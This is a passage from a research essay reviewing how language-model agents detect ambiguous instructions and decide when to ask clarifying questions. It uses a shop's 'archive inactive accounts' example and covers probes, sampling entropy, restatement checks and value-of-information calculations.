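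The builders often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which the models never did. The players asked 218 of these confirming questions. When blocks are easy to remove, trying something and checking it can be quicker than discussing it beforehand. But it sometimes went wrong. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", had to rebuild a lot, whereas a model first asked whether it should mirror the blocks.

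So a person who does not ask may have noticed the ambiguity and decided that a wrong guess would be easy to fix. The shop agent could reasonably do the same if one command restores archived accounts. If archiving erases them, asking "like that?" afterwards is too late.

### Why models may not ask

Researchers most often attribute this behaviour to training. Many chat models learn from people who compare possible responses and mark the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that these people usually see only the next response, not where the conversation would lead. A complete answer based on a misreading can then look better than a clarifying question. Su and Cardie also blame rewards of this kind but did not test the idea.

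Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users who interpreted the same instruction differently and had them answer the model's question. They then preferred whichever response led to the right final answer for more of these users. Models trained on these preferences gave answers that matched what the users meant 4 to 5 percent better than models trained on standard preferences. This supports the view that training affects whether models ask. *CLEAT* (2026) supports it too, as its specially trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Neither result shows that ordinary preference training made commercial models reluctant to ask.

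Differences between models also point to training. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Claude Haiku asked for clarification in 38 percent of runs in one harness (the program surrounding the model) and 45 percent in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent. The harness mattered much less than the model. Training is also the easiest explanation for why Qwen 3 Coder never asked unless it had to, since it asked well when it did.

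The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model asks for clarification. A quiz question implies that it has an answer, and a coding prompt that lists the steps from exploring the program to testing the repair has no step for asking. In *Ambig-SWE*, the share of vague reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about rose from 19 percent to 91 percent when the prompt was reworded. Su and Cardie's labelling task has the opposite bias, because it defines ambiguity and asks for a list of interpretations, which encourages a model to find ambiguity. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may therefore come partly from differences between the prompts.

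Many models asked about the wrong things even when they were free to ask. Weak monitoring is the better explanation for this, since neither training nor form accounts for it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models that recommend products or services. The models detected underspecified requests in only 10 percent of cases, but detected other kinds of flawed request in 63 to 77 percent. They were evidently willing to object to a request, but they seem to have treated leaving information out as a normal way of asking.

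Monitoring can fail in the same way when a program outside the model does it. One method has a model write several solutions to a programming task and asks the user a question if the solutions behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that between 11 and 49.7 percent of underspecified tasks, depending on the task set, received a wrong solution without any question because the solutions all behaved the same way. If every solution takes "inactive" to mean no recent login, their agreement is no evidence that the manager meant that.

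The best evidence against weak monitoring comes from the models' internal activity. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of three small models as they read AmbigQA questions. The probe distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with 91 to 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then shifted this activity in a chosen direction while the models processed ambiguous questions that they normally answered. The largest shift turned 54 to 69 percent of the responses into refusals or requests for clarification.

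If the probe detects ambiguity, the models have far more information about it than they report. But the probe may have learned to detect added detail instead, because the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added, such as "NBA" before "All-Star game". The intervention has a similar problem. The researchers derived its direction partly from questions the models had already declined to answer, so it may work by making a model more likely to decline any question.

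### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Both doubts about the probe are easy to test. Researchers could train it on Su and Cardie's 575 ambiguous and 425 naturally clear questions, matched for length and detail. They could also apply the intervention to clear questions. If the models decline these as often as ambiguous ones, the intervention changes their willingness to answer and provides no evidence of hidden knowledge of ambiguity.

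One could test the training explanation by having the same model label questions and answer them, before and after preference training. If this training suppresses a working signal, d′ for the labels should stay about the same while the model asks less often after training. One could test the effect of form by supplying passages unrelated to the question. If these reduce asking as much as relevant passages do, the mere presence of a passage is enough to make a model answer.

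If monitoring is weak instead, a model that becomes more willing to ask should increase its needless questions nearly as fast as its useful ones. The three prompts in *Ambig-SWE* are a rough version of this test, which Llama 3.1 70B failed and Claude Sonnet 4 passed. A stricter version would keep the wording of the instruction fixed, so that the model could not use it to decide when to ask. For example, an agent could receive "archive the inactive customer accounts" with two different databases, one where the login rule and the purchase rule select the same customers and one where they select different customers. An agent that has worked out whether the answer matters would ask what "inactive" means only in the second case. Asking in both cases would show that it was reacting to the word.

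## Which of the human exercises could work for a language model

The keyword exercise helps people tell which texts they have understood, and an AI agent could do something similar before it starts work. But copying the procedure unchanged would probably achieve nothing. If the shop manager's agent waits an hour and then writes five keywords for "archive the inactive customer accounts", it can take them straight from the instruction, which is still in its context.

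### Three ingredients of the keyword effect

In the human experiments, the exercise helped when readers came up with the keywords themselves, did so after their memory of the exact wording had faded, and then took a test that relied on the same kind of memory.

A delay works on people because they forget the wording of a text sooner than they lose their situation model. A language model computes each new word from the whole text in its input, so an instruction at the top is as complete after 500 steps as after one. The model also computes nothing between steps, so waiting alone should have no effect. Other work during the wait might make the model use the instruction less well, but the model could still copy from it. To get the same effect as forgetting, a program can start a new call to the model and leave the instruction out of the input.

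A language model that loses the instruction loses more than a reader who forgets the wording. The reader still has a situation model in long-term memory, but the language model has only its notes, so the exercise tests those notes. To replace a situation model, the notes have to include the purpose of the task, and five keywords are too few for that.

Producing the keywords is also different for a model. In Thiede and colleagues' experiments, a supplied list did not help readers, perhaps because they never found out how easily the keywords came to mind. A model writes five keywords for any instruction without visible effort, and once they are in its input, it processes them as if someone else had typed them there. A later judgment therefore can't draw on how hard they were to produce. A program can measure something similar by having the model produce several sets of keywords and checking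 how much they vary.

The third ingredient transfers best to language models. *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education* describes the keyword exercise as a "try-out test", which does not have to be identical to the real test. For an instruction, the real test is whether the agent does what the person intended, including in cases the wording does not mention. Deciding what to do in a few of those cases before acting is much closer to that test than listing keywords is.

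### Restating the instruction and rebuilding the task

Suppose the agent restates the manager's instruction without using the words "archive" or "inactive". A program then gives the restatement to several fresh copies, meaning new calls to the same model with nothing else in their history. The copies can read the database but not the original instruction, and each lists the accounts it would act on and what it would do to them.

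If the restatement is "put away the accounts of customers who are no longer active", some copies may judge activity by logins and others by purchases. In that case, the agent has replaced the manager's words with synonyms without deciding what they mean. If the restatement is "move every account with no login for 90 days to a separate table, so that it can be restored", the copies will probably produce the same list. But the agent has made up the 90 days, the choice of logins and the possibility of restoring the account. To find such additions, another model call compares the restatement with the instruction and marks everything the instruction does not support.

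No restatement of this instruction can pass both checks, because any definite version has to add something. The exercise should mainly help by turning unstated assumptions into text that the agent or the manager can check.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, come closest to testing the effect of removing the wording. They study formal specifications, which define precisely what a program must guarantee so that a machine can verify it. A verified program can still be wrong if the specification does not match what its author wanted. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

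In claimcheck, one model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the request. A second model, the judge, then compares the description with the request. Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, they had rewritten the specification without changing its meaning, so a model could not do well just by detecting edits. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The single model in the top row had the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as the judge in claimcheck.

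| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the request with the specification | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind description, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind description, judge does not see the specification | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the request accounts for only part of this gain. When the researchers showed the request to the model writing the description, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the correct specifications. The share of defective ones caught rose from 92.3 to 94.5 percent in Dafny and fell from 95.9 to 88.4 percent in Lean. The researchers had argued that a model that knows the request expects the specification to match it and too readily concludes that it does, but in that case hiding the request should mainly help catch defective specifications.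 Another possible explanation for the gain is that comparing two English texts is easier than comparing English with a formal language.

Stronger models also gained less. In the version where the judge also saw the specification, the weakest judge improved by up to 27 points and the strongest did not improve.

The shop could use the same method to check the agent's query. A model that had not seen the instruction would describe what the query does, and a second model would compare that description with the manager's request. This might well catch a query that selects the wrong column. But the second model could accept "selects accounts with no login for 90 days" as a fair reading of "inactive", so the shop would still need the check on additions.

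A fresh copy can also answer questions from the restatement alone. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) does this with written specifications of existing programs, and distinguishes gaps from contradictions. The specification omitted the text of one error message, which is a gap. The model also answered from the specification that users leaving an administration menu go to the sign-on screen, which contradicted the answer taken from the program. In the accounts example, one could ask whether a customer can get an archived account back. If the restatement does not answer this, the agent has probably not considered it.

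A model can preserve its interpretation of a text quite well even when the wording changes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test in which a model translated each of 144 requirements for a medical pump into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. The two logical versions were equivalent for 135 requirements without repair and for the other nine after one repair, although some of the reconstructed texts paraphrased the original heavily.

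### Working out concrete cases

The agent can also test its interpretation of the instruction on particular customers before it writes a query. For each customer, it decides how the instruction applies and quotes the words that determine the answer.

| Customer | Login rule | Purchase rule |
|---|---|---|
| Browses every week, last bought something two years ago | Keep | Archive |
| Bought a sofa five months ago, has not logged in since | Archive | Keep |
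| Has neither logged in nor bought anything for three years | Archive | Archive |

The manager's words settle only the last case. The agent can now count how many customers of the other two kinds are in the database. If there are none, the doubt about "inactive" makes no difference. If there are 4,000, the agent can tell the manager which customers the doubt affects. Considering cases can also reveal doubts about purpose, as with the absent customer whose subscription is paid until March.

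This exercise should help more than keywords, because it makes the agent do what the real task will require. Programmers have used a version of it for some time. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TiCoder, a 2024 system that generated tests for a planned program, asked the user whether the tests were right, and used the answers to rank possible programs.

Fang and colleagues use cases to decide which questions are worth asking at all. In their method, a model first collects many possible questions about a programming request, each with two plausible answers. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers, and has to cite the passage that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two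 of the three programs agree on it. If o_A(x) and o_B(x) are the stable outputs for input x under the two answers, the question stays on the list when

o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x) for at least one input x

Requiring two programs to agree prevents a single coding error from being mistaken for an ambiguity. In the accounts example, three queries would use the login rule and three would use the purchase rule. One customer who logs in every week to browse but buys nothing would be enough to make their results differ.

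The researchers compared this method with three others on 419 underspecified and 80 complete requests, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With direct prompting, the model decided whether to ask. ClarifyGPT (2024) wrote several programs for the same request and asked a clarifying question if they behaved differently. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used a separate agent to look for missing information. Precision is the share of a method's questions that matched one on a reference list, recall is the share of reference questions that the method asked, and F1 is their harmonic mean. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four models.

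| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Separate agent (Edwards and Schuster) | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA (Fang and colleagues) | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

CONTRA did best, though it still missed more than 60 percent of the reference questions. Running the programs helped modestly. It raised GPT-5-mini's precision from 28 to 36 percent but lowered its recall from 39 to 35 percent, because it also removed some questions that the agent should have asked. Precision fell slightly more, to 26 percent, without the check on whether the request already gave the answer. That check needs the original wording, so a program should hide the instruction only in the steps where hiding it helps.

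The shared inputs in CONTRA are invented, so they show only that an answer could matter. The login rule and the purchase rule might still select the same customers in this shop. An agent with access to the database can check by running both queries on the real records without changing them.

### Sampling several readings

A program can also ask the same model ten times, in separate calls, what the manager means. It allows some randomness in the choice of words, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses entropy to measure how evenly the answers spread across the groups. If seven answers give the login rule and three the purchase rule, the entropy is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. If all ten say that archiving moves an account to a separate table, the entropy for that word is zero. The answers should scatter if the model has no stable interpretation. Readers get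 a similar cue from delayed keywords, which come slowly when a reader has not formed a clear idea of the text.

Early methods did not separate interpretations of a request from answers to it very well. CLAM (2022) studied whether a model should answer a question directly or ask for clarification. ClarifyGPT sampled whole programs, which can differ because the request is unclear or because some of them contain mistakes. Fang and colleagues give this as a reason ClarifyGPT asks many needless questions.

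Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, sampled interpretations of a request directly. A model wrote one clarifying question about the request, then answered it ten times as if it were the user. Another model grouped the answers that meant the same, and Zhang and Choi used the entropy of the groups to measure doubt. When the request asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80 percent of the simulated users meant awards won and 20 percent meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. When it asked for a translation of "There, on the trunk", 60 percent meant the back of a car and 40 percent meant a storage chest or suitcase, which gives 0.97 bits.

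An advantage of this measure is that a reading hardly any simulated user chooses adds little entropy, so the model need not ask about every possible second reading. Zhang and Choi note that someone who says "She's from Boston" typically does not mean Boston, Georgia.

They tested the method with GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models on answering questions, translating from English into French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A good measure had to pick out the requests where clarification would improve the result, which were those where the model's first guess was wrong and it could do better once it knew what the user meant.

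The method had the highest area under the ROC curve in four of six combinations of model and task, but its values ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. It did best with GPT-3 on answering questions. Clarifying the 30 percent of questions chosen by the method produced 49 percent of the improvement from clarifying all of them, compared with 30 percent for a random choice. An older method that sampled answers rather than readings produced the same improvement, and its area was almost the same, at 0.625 compared with 0.628. The newer method had a clearer advantage for judging sentences with the smaller LLaMA-2 model, at 0.531 compared with 0.467, but both figures are close to guessing.

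These models are now very old, and newer ones may be much better at imagining what users want. But all the simulated users answer the same question, so the entropy can only reflect the doubt that question addresses, and better models would only partly remove this weakness. If the shop agent asks which customer table to use, ten varied answers would not reveal that "inactive" is ambiguous.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

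A restatement, a fresh copy's reading and ten sampled readings may all come from the same model. If training has taught that model to read "inactive" as "no recent login", they will probably all agree on that meaning, and the agent will go ahead with the wrong rule. Similarly, a delay would not have led the new employee with the newsletter to doubt her idea, which was coherent but wrong.

Agreement between copies is weaker evidence of a correct reading when the copies often make the same mistakes. Suppose a program samples readings for 100 instructions. For 70 of them, every copy gives the intended reading, and for 20, every copy gives the same wrong one. The copies disagree on the other ten, and the agent's final choice is wrong in five. Without sampling, the agent would misread 25 percent of the instructions. It misreads half of those on which the copies disagree, but it also misreads 20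 of the 90 on which they agree, or 22 percent, so agreement hardly lowers the chance of error. If mistakes were independent and each copy had a 25 percent chance of error, ten copies would all be wrong about once in a million instructions.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that sampled programs share mistakes often enough to matter. Translating a reading back and forth has the same problem. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) warns that the same error in both directions can preserve a false claim. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses such a round trip and treats success as reassurance, not proof, that the result matches the original intent. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that round trips are not always a reliable guide even to the quality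 of the first translation.

One reply is that a program can ask the model for a second reading instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. CONTRA requires the model to propose two plausible answers to each question, even if it would choose the same one every time. A model that always reads "inactive" as the login rule can very likely still name the purchase rule when asked what else the word could mean. This method depends on the model's knowledge of the language rather than on its habits, so it does not help if the model has never encountered the intended meaning, such as a rule that only this company uses. It can also produce far-fetched alternatives.

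The agent can also look for evidence outside the model. The database documentation may define "inactive", or last year's archiving job may show which rule the shop applied. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration* recommends independent checks for this reason, and suggests that before asking a person, the agent run any checks that could distinguish between readings of the instruction.

Using a different model for the second reading helps only where the two models tend to interpret instructions differently. Models trained on much the same text may well interpret "inactive customer" the same way.

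The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat agreement among the agent's copies as permission to go ahead, but it does not count against treating disagreement as a reason to look further. A company could measure how far to trust agreement by recording what its managers turned out to want and calculating how often the agent was right when its copies agreed.

### Exercises that leave the wording in place

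The remaining human exercises do not require anyone to forget the text, so they are easier to copy. They also seem less likely to give a model a new cue.

An agent can explain an instruction to itself by writing out what each part means and how the parts fit together before it judges whether the request is clear. This could improve its understanding. An agent that has to explain why the archiving comes before the newsletter may work out that the manager wants to take former customers off the mailing list. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which prompting models to reflect improved their reasoning and how faithfully they expressed their uncertainty. But the explanation then becomes part of the input, and long reasoning can leave a model more confident in a mistake. It may be safer to have the agent list the possible readings before it explains any of them.

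Reading a text twice helps some people because the first reading takes up most of their attention. A language model could benefit for a different reason, which is that most such models can draw only on earlier words when processing each word. In "Archive the inactive accounts before you send the newsletter", the model processes "archive" before it reaches "newsletter". If the program includes the instruction twice, the model can draw on the whole instruction when it processes the second "archive". The benefit should be small for a short instruction, since the model can draw on every word when it writes its response anyway. As with self-explaining, any improvement would be in the model's understanding, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to become better at judging what it has understood.

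Telling readers that the test would require inferences had one of the largest effects in people. The equivalent for a model is to tell it that what counts is what the user wanted but did not say. Matsnev's prompt does this by telling the agent to ask itself whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has something specific in mind. A rating of 0.5 means that the agent would be guessing at the user's preference. Matsnev reports that the method works better than existing ones on several benchmarks. However, the method also has the agent rate its confidence in the action separately, so the improvement may not come from the wording about unstated preferences.

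Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, asked models directly about goals that a person had not stated. In their example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and causes overdraft fees. The experiments used 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. The models saw the person's plan, the false beliefs behind it, and some of the person's goals, and had to name all the goals.

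Qwen3.5-27B found between 37 and 75 percent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem and the prompt, and Gemma-4-26B found between 25 and 49 percent. No model asked a question unprompted. Some also invented goals, as Mistral-Small-24B did in 82 percent of its answers to one set of block problems, so a model that looks for unstated wishes may find some that the person does not have. The study did not test models without telling them to look for hidden goals, so it shows how hard the task is but not how much that instruction helps.

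### A separate detector of missing information

An agent repairing a program has to find the right files, write code and run tests, and may not check whether the request was complete. Edwards and Schuster gave that check to a separate intent agent, which reads the history of the work and looks for missing information while the main agent explores the program and edits the code. They used vague versions of reports about real software problems, and both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

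Edwards and Schuster found that the pair solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that did both jobs. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study, an agent that could not ask questions solved 54.8 percent, and an agent with the complete reports solved 70.4 percent. The pair therefore recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 percentage points lost to the vague reports. With another model, Kimi K2.6, separating the jobs raised the rate from 61.6 to 69.4 percent.

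The detector also seems to have chosen its tasks well. With Claude, the pair asked questions on 68.8 percent of the tasks. On the rest it solved about 77 percent, nearly the same as the agent that could not ask. The pair solved 66 percent of the tasks where it did ask. These figures imply that the agent that could not ask solved only about 44 percent of those same tasks. Some of them were probably harder, but the 22-point improvement suggests that many lacked something the user could supply. Kimi K2.6 was less selective, asking on 87 percent of the tasks. On the tasks where it asked, it averaged 8.7 questions, compared with Claude's 3.1.

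The separation itself may not have made the difference. A second agent also adds computation and repeatedly raises the issue of missing information, and a single agent with regular reminders might do as well. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, the separate agent was only slightly better than direct prompting. It found a few more of the reference questions but also asked more needless ones. The requests in that comparison were for single programs, and separation may help most in long tasks, where the main agent has much else to attend to.

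Other methods separate the two kinds of doubt without a second agent. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, does this for each setting of the tools an agent uses, distinguishing what the user wants from what the model predicts. In the shop example, the cut-off date and the type of archiving would be two such settings, and an agent could be sure about one and doubtful about the other.

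### An experiment on delayed generation

Nobody seems to have published a test of delayed generation in language models. Claimcheck removes the wording, but it evaluates specifications. Zhang and Choi's simulated users answer with the request still in view. An experiment with four conditions could test the analogy directly.

Researchers would need a large set of instructions, some clear and some not, with a record of what the person giving each one wanted. The model would read an instruction, write a short account of the task in its own words, and carry it out in a test copy of the database. A program would score the result. The model would then receive its account in a new call, go through one of the four conditions, and estimate the chance that the result was what the person wanted. Because the model has already done the task, the exercise can change only its judgment. The account takes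 the place of a reader's long-term memory, so it should avoid the instruction's words as far as possible.

| | Instruction still in the input | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes five keywords | Like immediate keywords | Like delayed keywords |
| Model reads five keywords from another run | Comparison condition | Like reading a supplied list after a delay |

The outcome is relative accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, A, for how well the estimates separate successes from failures. If the human effect carries over, removing the instruction should help mainly when the model writes its own keywords. The quantity to test is therefore

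I = (A(written, removed) − A(written, present)) − (A(read, removed) − A(read, present))

If delayed keywords raise A from 0.64 to 0.80, about the rise found in adults, and nothing else has any effect, then I is 0.16. With 2,000 instructions, half of them carried out as intended, the standard error of I would be about 0.024 if the four conditions varied independently. The actual error should be smaller because all four conditions use the same instructions. A value of I near zero, with a confidence interval that excludes 0.10, would refute the analogy, even if the model's judgments were better in some conditions than in others.

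We have good reason to expect such a result, because a model processes its own keywords and supplied ones in the same way. Removing the instruction might then help equally in both rows. That would still be useful to the shop manager, but the explanation would have to be that the model judges a reading better when it cannot refer to the original words. If removal made no difference in either row, developers could leave the instruction in place and work on better cues instead.

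Two additions would help to find those cues. In one, the program would give the model a measure of how much its keywords varied over ten attempts, a signal similar to the ease of retrieval that people can feel. In the other, the model would decide three borderline cases instead of writing keywords. If only the borderline cases improved its judgments, the human exercise would be useful because it resembles the test, and the keywords and delay would be unnecessary.

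## When a doubt should lead to a clarifying question

An agent that finds a second meaning of "inactive" need not ask the manager which one was intended. Asking takes the manager's time, and the answer may not change what the agent does. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of a piece of information to someone making a choice, and several research groups have recently applied their method to language models.

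### What an answer is worth

Let p(i) be the probability that reading i is the intended one, and U(i, a) the payoff of action a if it is. An agent that acts now has to choose one action without knowing the right reading, so the best it can expect is

V_now = maxₐ Σᵢ p(i) U(i, a)

If it learned the right reading first, it could choose the best action for that reading, and would expect

V_informed = Σᵢ p(i) maxₐ U(i, a)

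The value of a perfect answer is V_informed − V_now. If the same action is best under every reading, this difference is zero, however unsure the agent is about which reading is intended.

A real answer can be vague or mistaken, so it is worth at most as much as a perfect one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore average over the answers y that a user might give to a question q:

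VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V_now(y) − V_now

Here V_now(y) is the payoff the agent can expect after hearing y. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking it. It then repeats the calculation, and acts when no remaining question is worth its penalty.

Suppose the manager probably means the login rule, but there is a 15 percent chance they mean the purchase rule. Undoing the wrong archiving takes 40 minutes, and a question takes the manager 5 minutes to read and answer. The table shows the minutes lost.

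| | Manager means the login rule (85%) | Manager means the purchase rule (15%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive by the login rule | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| Archive by the purchase rule | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Ask, then archive | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Acting at once on the likelier rule wastes 6 minutes on average. A reply that was certain to settle the matter would save those 6 minutes, which makes asking just worthwhile. If one reply in three were something like "you know, the inactive ones", asking would save only 4 minutes on average and would no longer be worthwhile.

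When every mistake costs about the same, the rule becomes very simple. If p is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question, asking pays when

p > c / L

With the figures above, the threshold is 5/40, or 12.5 percent. If archiving erases the customers' data and the loss is 2,000 minutes of work, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued that people in conversation aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes" rather than certainty. The ratio c/L is one way to quantify that standard. The same understanding of "inactive" may be sufficient for moving accounts to another table but not for erasing them.

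However, "archive" is also ambiguous, so the agent may not know how much time a mistake would waste. If there is a 10 percent chance that archiving erases the data, the expected loss from a mistake is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 236 minutes, and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 2.1 percent. A small doubt about whether the action can be undone therefore matters more than a larger doubt about which customers the manager means. The database's documentation is also more likely to settle the first doubt than the second.

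### Why a good ranking is not enough

If the chance of a misreading is really 15 percent but the agent puts it at 2 percent, it calculates an expected loss of 0.8 minutes and goes ahead, although asking would have taken less time on average. The agent may still rank instructions perfectly by how likely it is to have misread them, so an exercise that improved only the ranking, as delayed keywords did in people, would not fix this problem.

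Underestimating the chance of a misunderstanding does the most harm when the resulting mistake would take a moderate amount of time to undo. If a question takes 5 minutes and an agent estimates a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding when the true chance is 15 percent, it asks only when a mistake would take more than 250 minutes to undo. It should ask from about 33 minutes upwards. Below 33 minutes it is right to go ahead, and above 250 it asks anyway. But if a mistake would take four hours to undo, the agent calculates an expected loss of 4.8 minutes and goes ahead, when the true expected loss is 36 minutes.

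For irreversible actions, a threshold of 0.25 percent requires the agent to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misreading from a one-in-a-hundred chance, and few companies could check whether it can. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent misreads fewer than 0.25 percent of some kind of instruction, a company would need to see it read about 1,200 of them in a row correctly. Until then, the company may as well have the agent ask for confirmation before every irreversible action, whatever the agent's own estimate.

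Dong and colleagues compared their rule with agents that keep asking until their stated confidence reaches a fixed level. In one task, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10 points. If another question would raise the chance of a right guess by five percentage points, it is worth 0.05 points for the animal and 0.5 for the disease. If each question deducts 0.1 points, the agent should ask only about the disease, but a confidence threshold treats the two cases alike. The other tasks were recommending flights and shopping online from requests with details removed. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

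The rule has no threshold to tune, but it still relies on the model's own estimates of how likely each reading is and how the user would reply. *CLEAT* tests a similar rule with Qwen3-4B, a small model that predicts its chance of success with and without asking a question. When the task was to decide whether an instruction needed clarification, the rule raised the share of right decisions from 66 to 72 percent. In a guessing game, it lowered the score from 49 to 39 percent. One likely reason is that small models often predict their own success badly, so the rule can lead to the wrong choice even when the arithmetic is correct.

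### Alternatives to asking

Asking is only one way to reduce the expected harm from a misreading. The table compares several for the accounts example, again with a 15 percent chance that the login rule is wrong. The assumptions are invented to illustrate how one could make the comparison.

| What the agent does | Assumption | Manager's expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | Undoing a mistake takes 40 minutes | 6 |
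| Asks | A question takes 5 minutes | 5 |
| States its assumption after archiving | The note takes 1 minute to read; the manager catches four in five mistakes early, when undoing them takes 10 minutes | 3.4 |
| Shows two short lists of accounts | Choosing between them takes 3 minutes | 3 |
| Looks the rule up, and asks if that fails | Documentation or last year's archiving settles it half the time | 2.5 |
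| Marks the accounts and archives them a week later | The manager notices any mistake in time, and unmarking takes 10 minutes | 1.5 |

Looking the matter up uses the agent's time instead of the manager's. The agent should usually do this first, as the Claude Sonnet models did when they explored a program before asking about it. But the agent can find only what someone has written down, and the shop may have changed its rule since last year.

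A stated assumption is useful only if the manager reads it while the mistake is still easy to fix. After an irreversible action, it only explains what went wrong. Showing several versions avoids this problem and also helps a manager who has never decided what "inactive" should mean.

Sometimes the agent can avoid asking by doing the work in a way that suits more than one reading of the instruction. In an example from *CLEAT*, a user asks for a program that calculates the average of a column in a table but does not say which column. Before training, the model wrote a program that always used the first column. After training, it wrote one that lets the user name the column. The shop agent could similarly archive only the accounts that are inactive under both rules and report the rest. The job would be incomplete, but no customer would be archived by mistake.

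A reversible first step reduces the harm from a mistake, not its probability, so it helps most where a mistake would otherwise be permanent. Marking accounts for later erasure reduces a possible loss from 2,000 minutes to 10. But the agent has to check that marking them still serves the manager's purpose. If the newsletter goes out on Friday and the marked accounts are still in the main table, the customers who have left will get it.

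Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include users' corrections in the calculation. In their method, the value of acting is the expected benefit of the action plus whatever the agent can gain from a later correction, minus the burden of giving that correction. The agent asks first only if asking is worth more than acting.

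They tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the agent's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, their agent asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and needed fewer exchanges even counting the corrections. Agents using the other methods asked more questions and needed more exchanges.

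The simulated user checked every answer against the intended meaning of its instruction. But a manager who receives the message "412 accounts archived" cannot tell from it that the agent used the wrong rule. An agent that relies on corrections should therefore report its work in a way that makes mistakes visible, such as by naming a few customers whose accounts the other rule would not have archived.

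### Choosing which question to ask

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose questions by looking at possible solutions. In a game of guessing animals, the model lists 20 animals that fit what it knows so far, proposes five questions, and answers each question for each animal. It then asks the question that divides the animals most evenly, as measured by the entropy of the answers. A split of 10 and 10 scores 1 bit, and a split of 18 and 2 scores 0.47 bits. If all the animals are equally likely, an even split leaves the fewest to choose from on average.

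The method led to the right animal in fewer rounds than just telling the model to ask a question, though the advantage was smaller for the stronger of two GPT models. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities made the questions clearly worse, probably because the animals it gave high probabilities were often not the ones in the game. The method does not determine whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking, which Kobalczyk and colleagues describe as equally important problems.

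Suri and colleagues apply a similar idea to the settings of an agent's tools. Each candidate c is a complete command, and π(c) is the probability that it is the one the user wants. The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the best candidate:

EVPI(q) = E[max π(c) after the answer] − max π(c) now

If the archiving tool has two settings, one for login or purchase and one for move or erase, there are four candidates. If each has a probability of 25 percent, asking about one setting raises the highest probability to 50 percent, and the question is worth that increase, 0.25. The method subtracts a penalty from this value for each time the agent has asked about the same setting. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth too little compared with the probability of the best candidate. Suri and colleagues report that their agent covered 7 to 39 percent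 more of what ambiguous tasks required than other methods did, and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

This formula treats every wrong setting as equally bad. Suppose the archiving tool also writes a summary in one of ten file formats, and the agent already knows which accounts to archive. With 20 equally likely candidates, asking about the file format is worth 0.45 and asking about erasing is worth only 0.05, so the agent would ask about the format first. It would probably ask about erasing next, but if the manager answers only one question, it should be the one about erasing. Including how harmful each mistake is in the formula would correct this.

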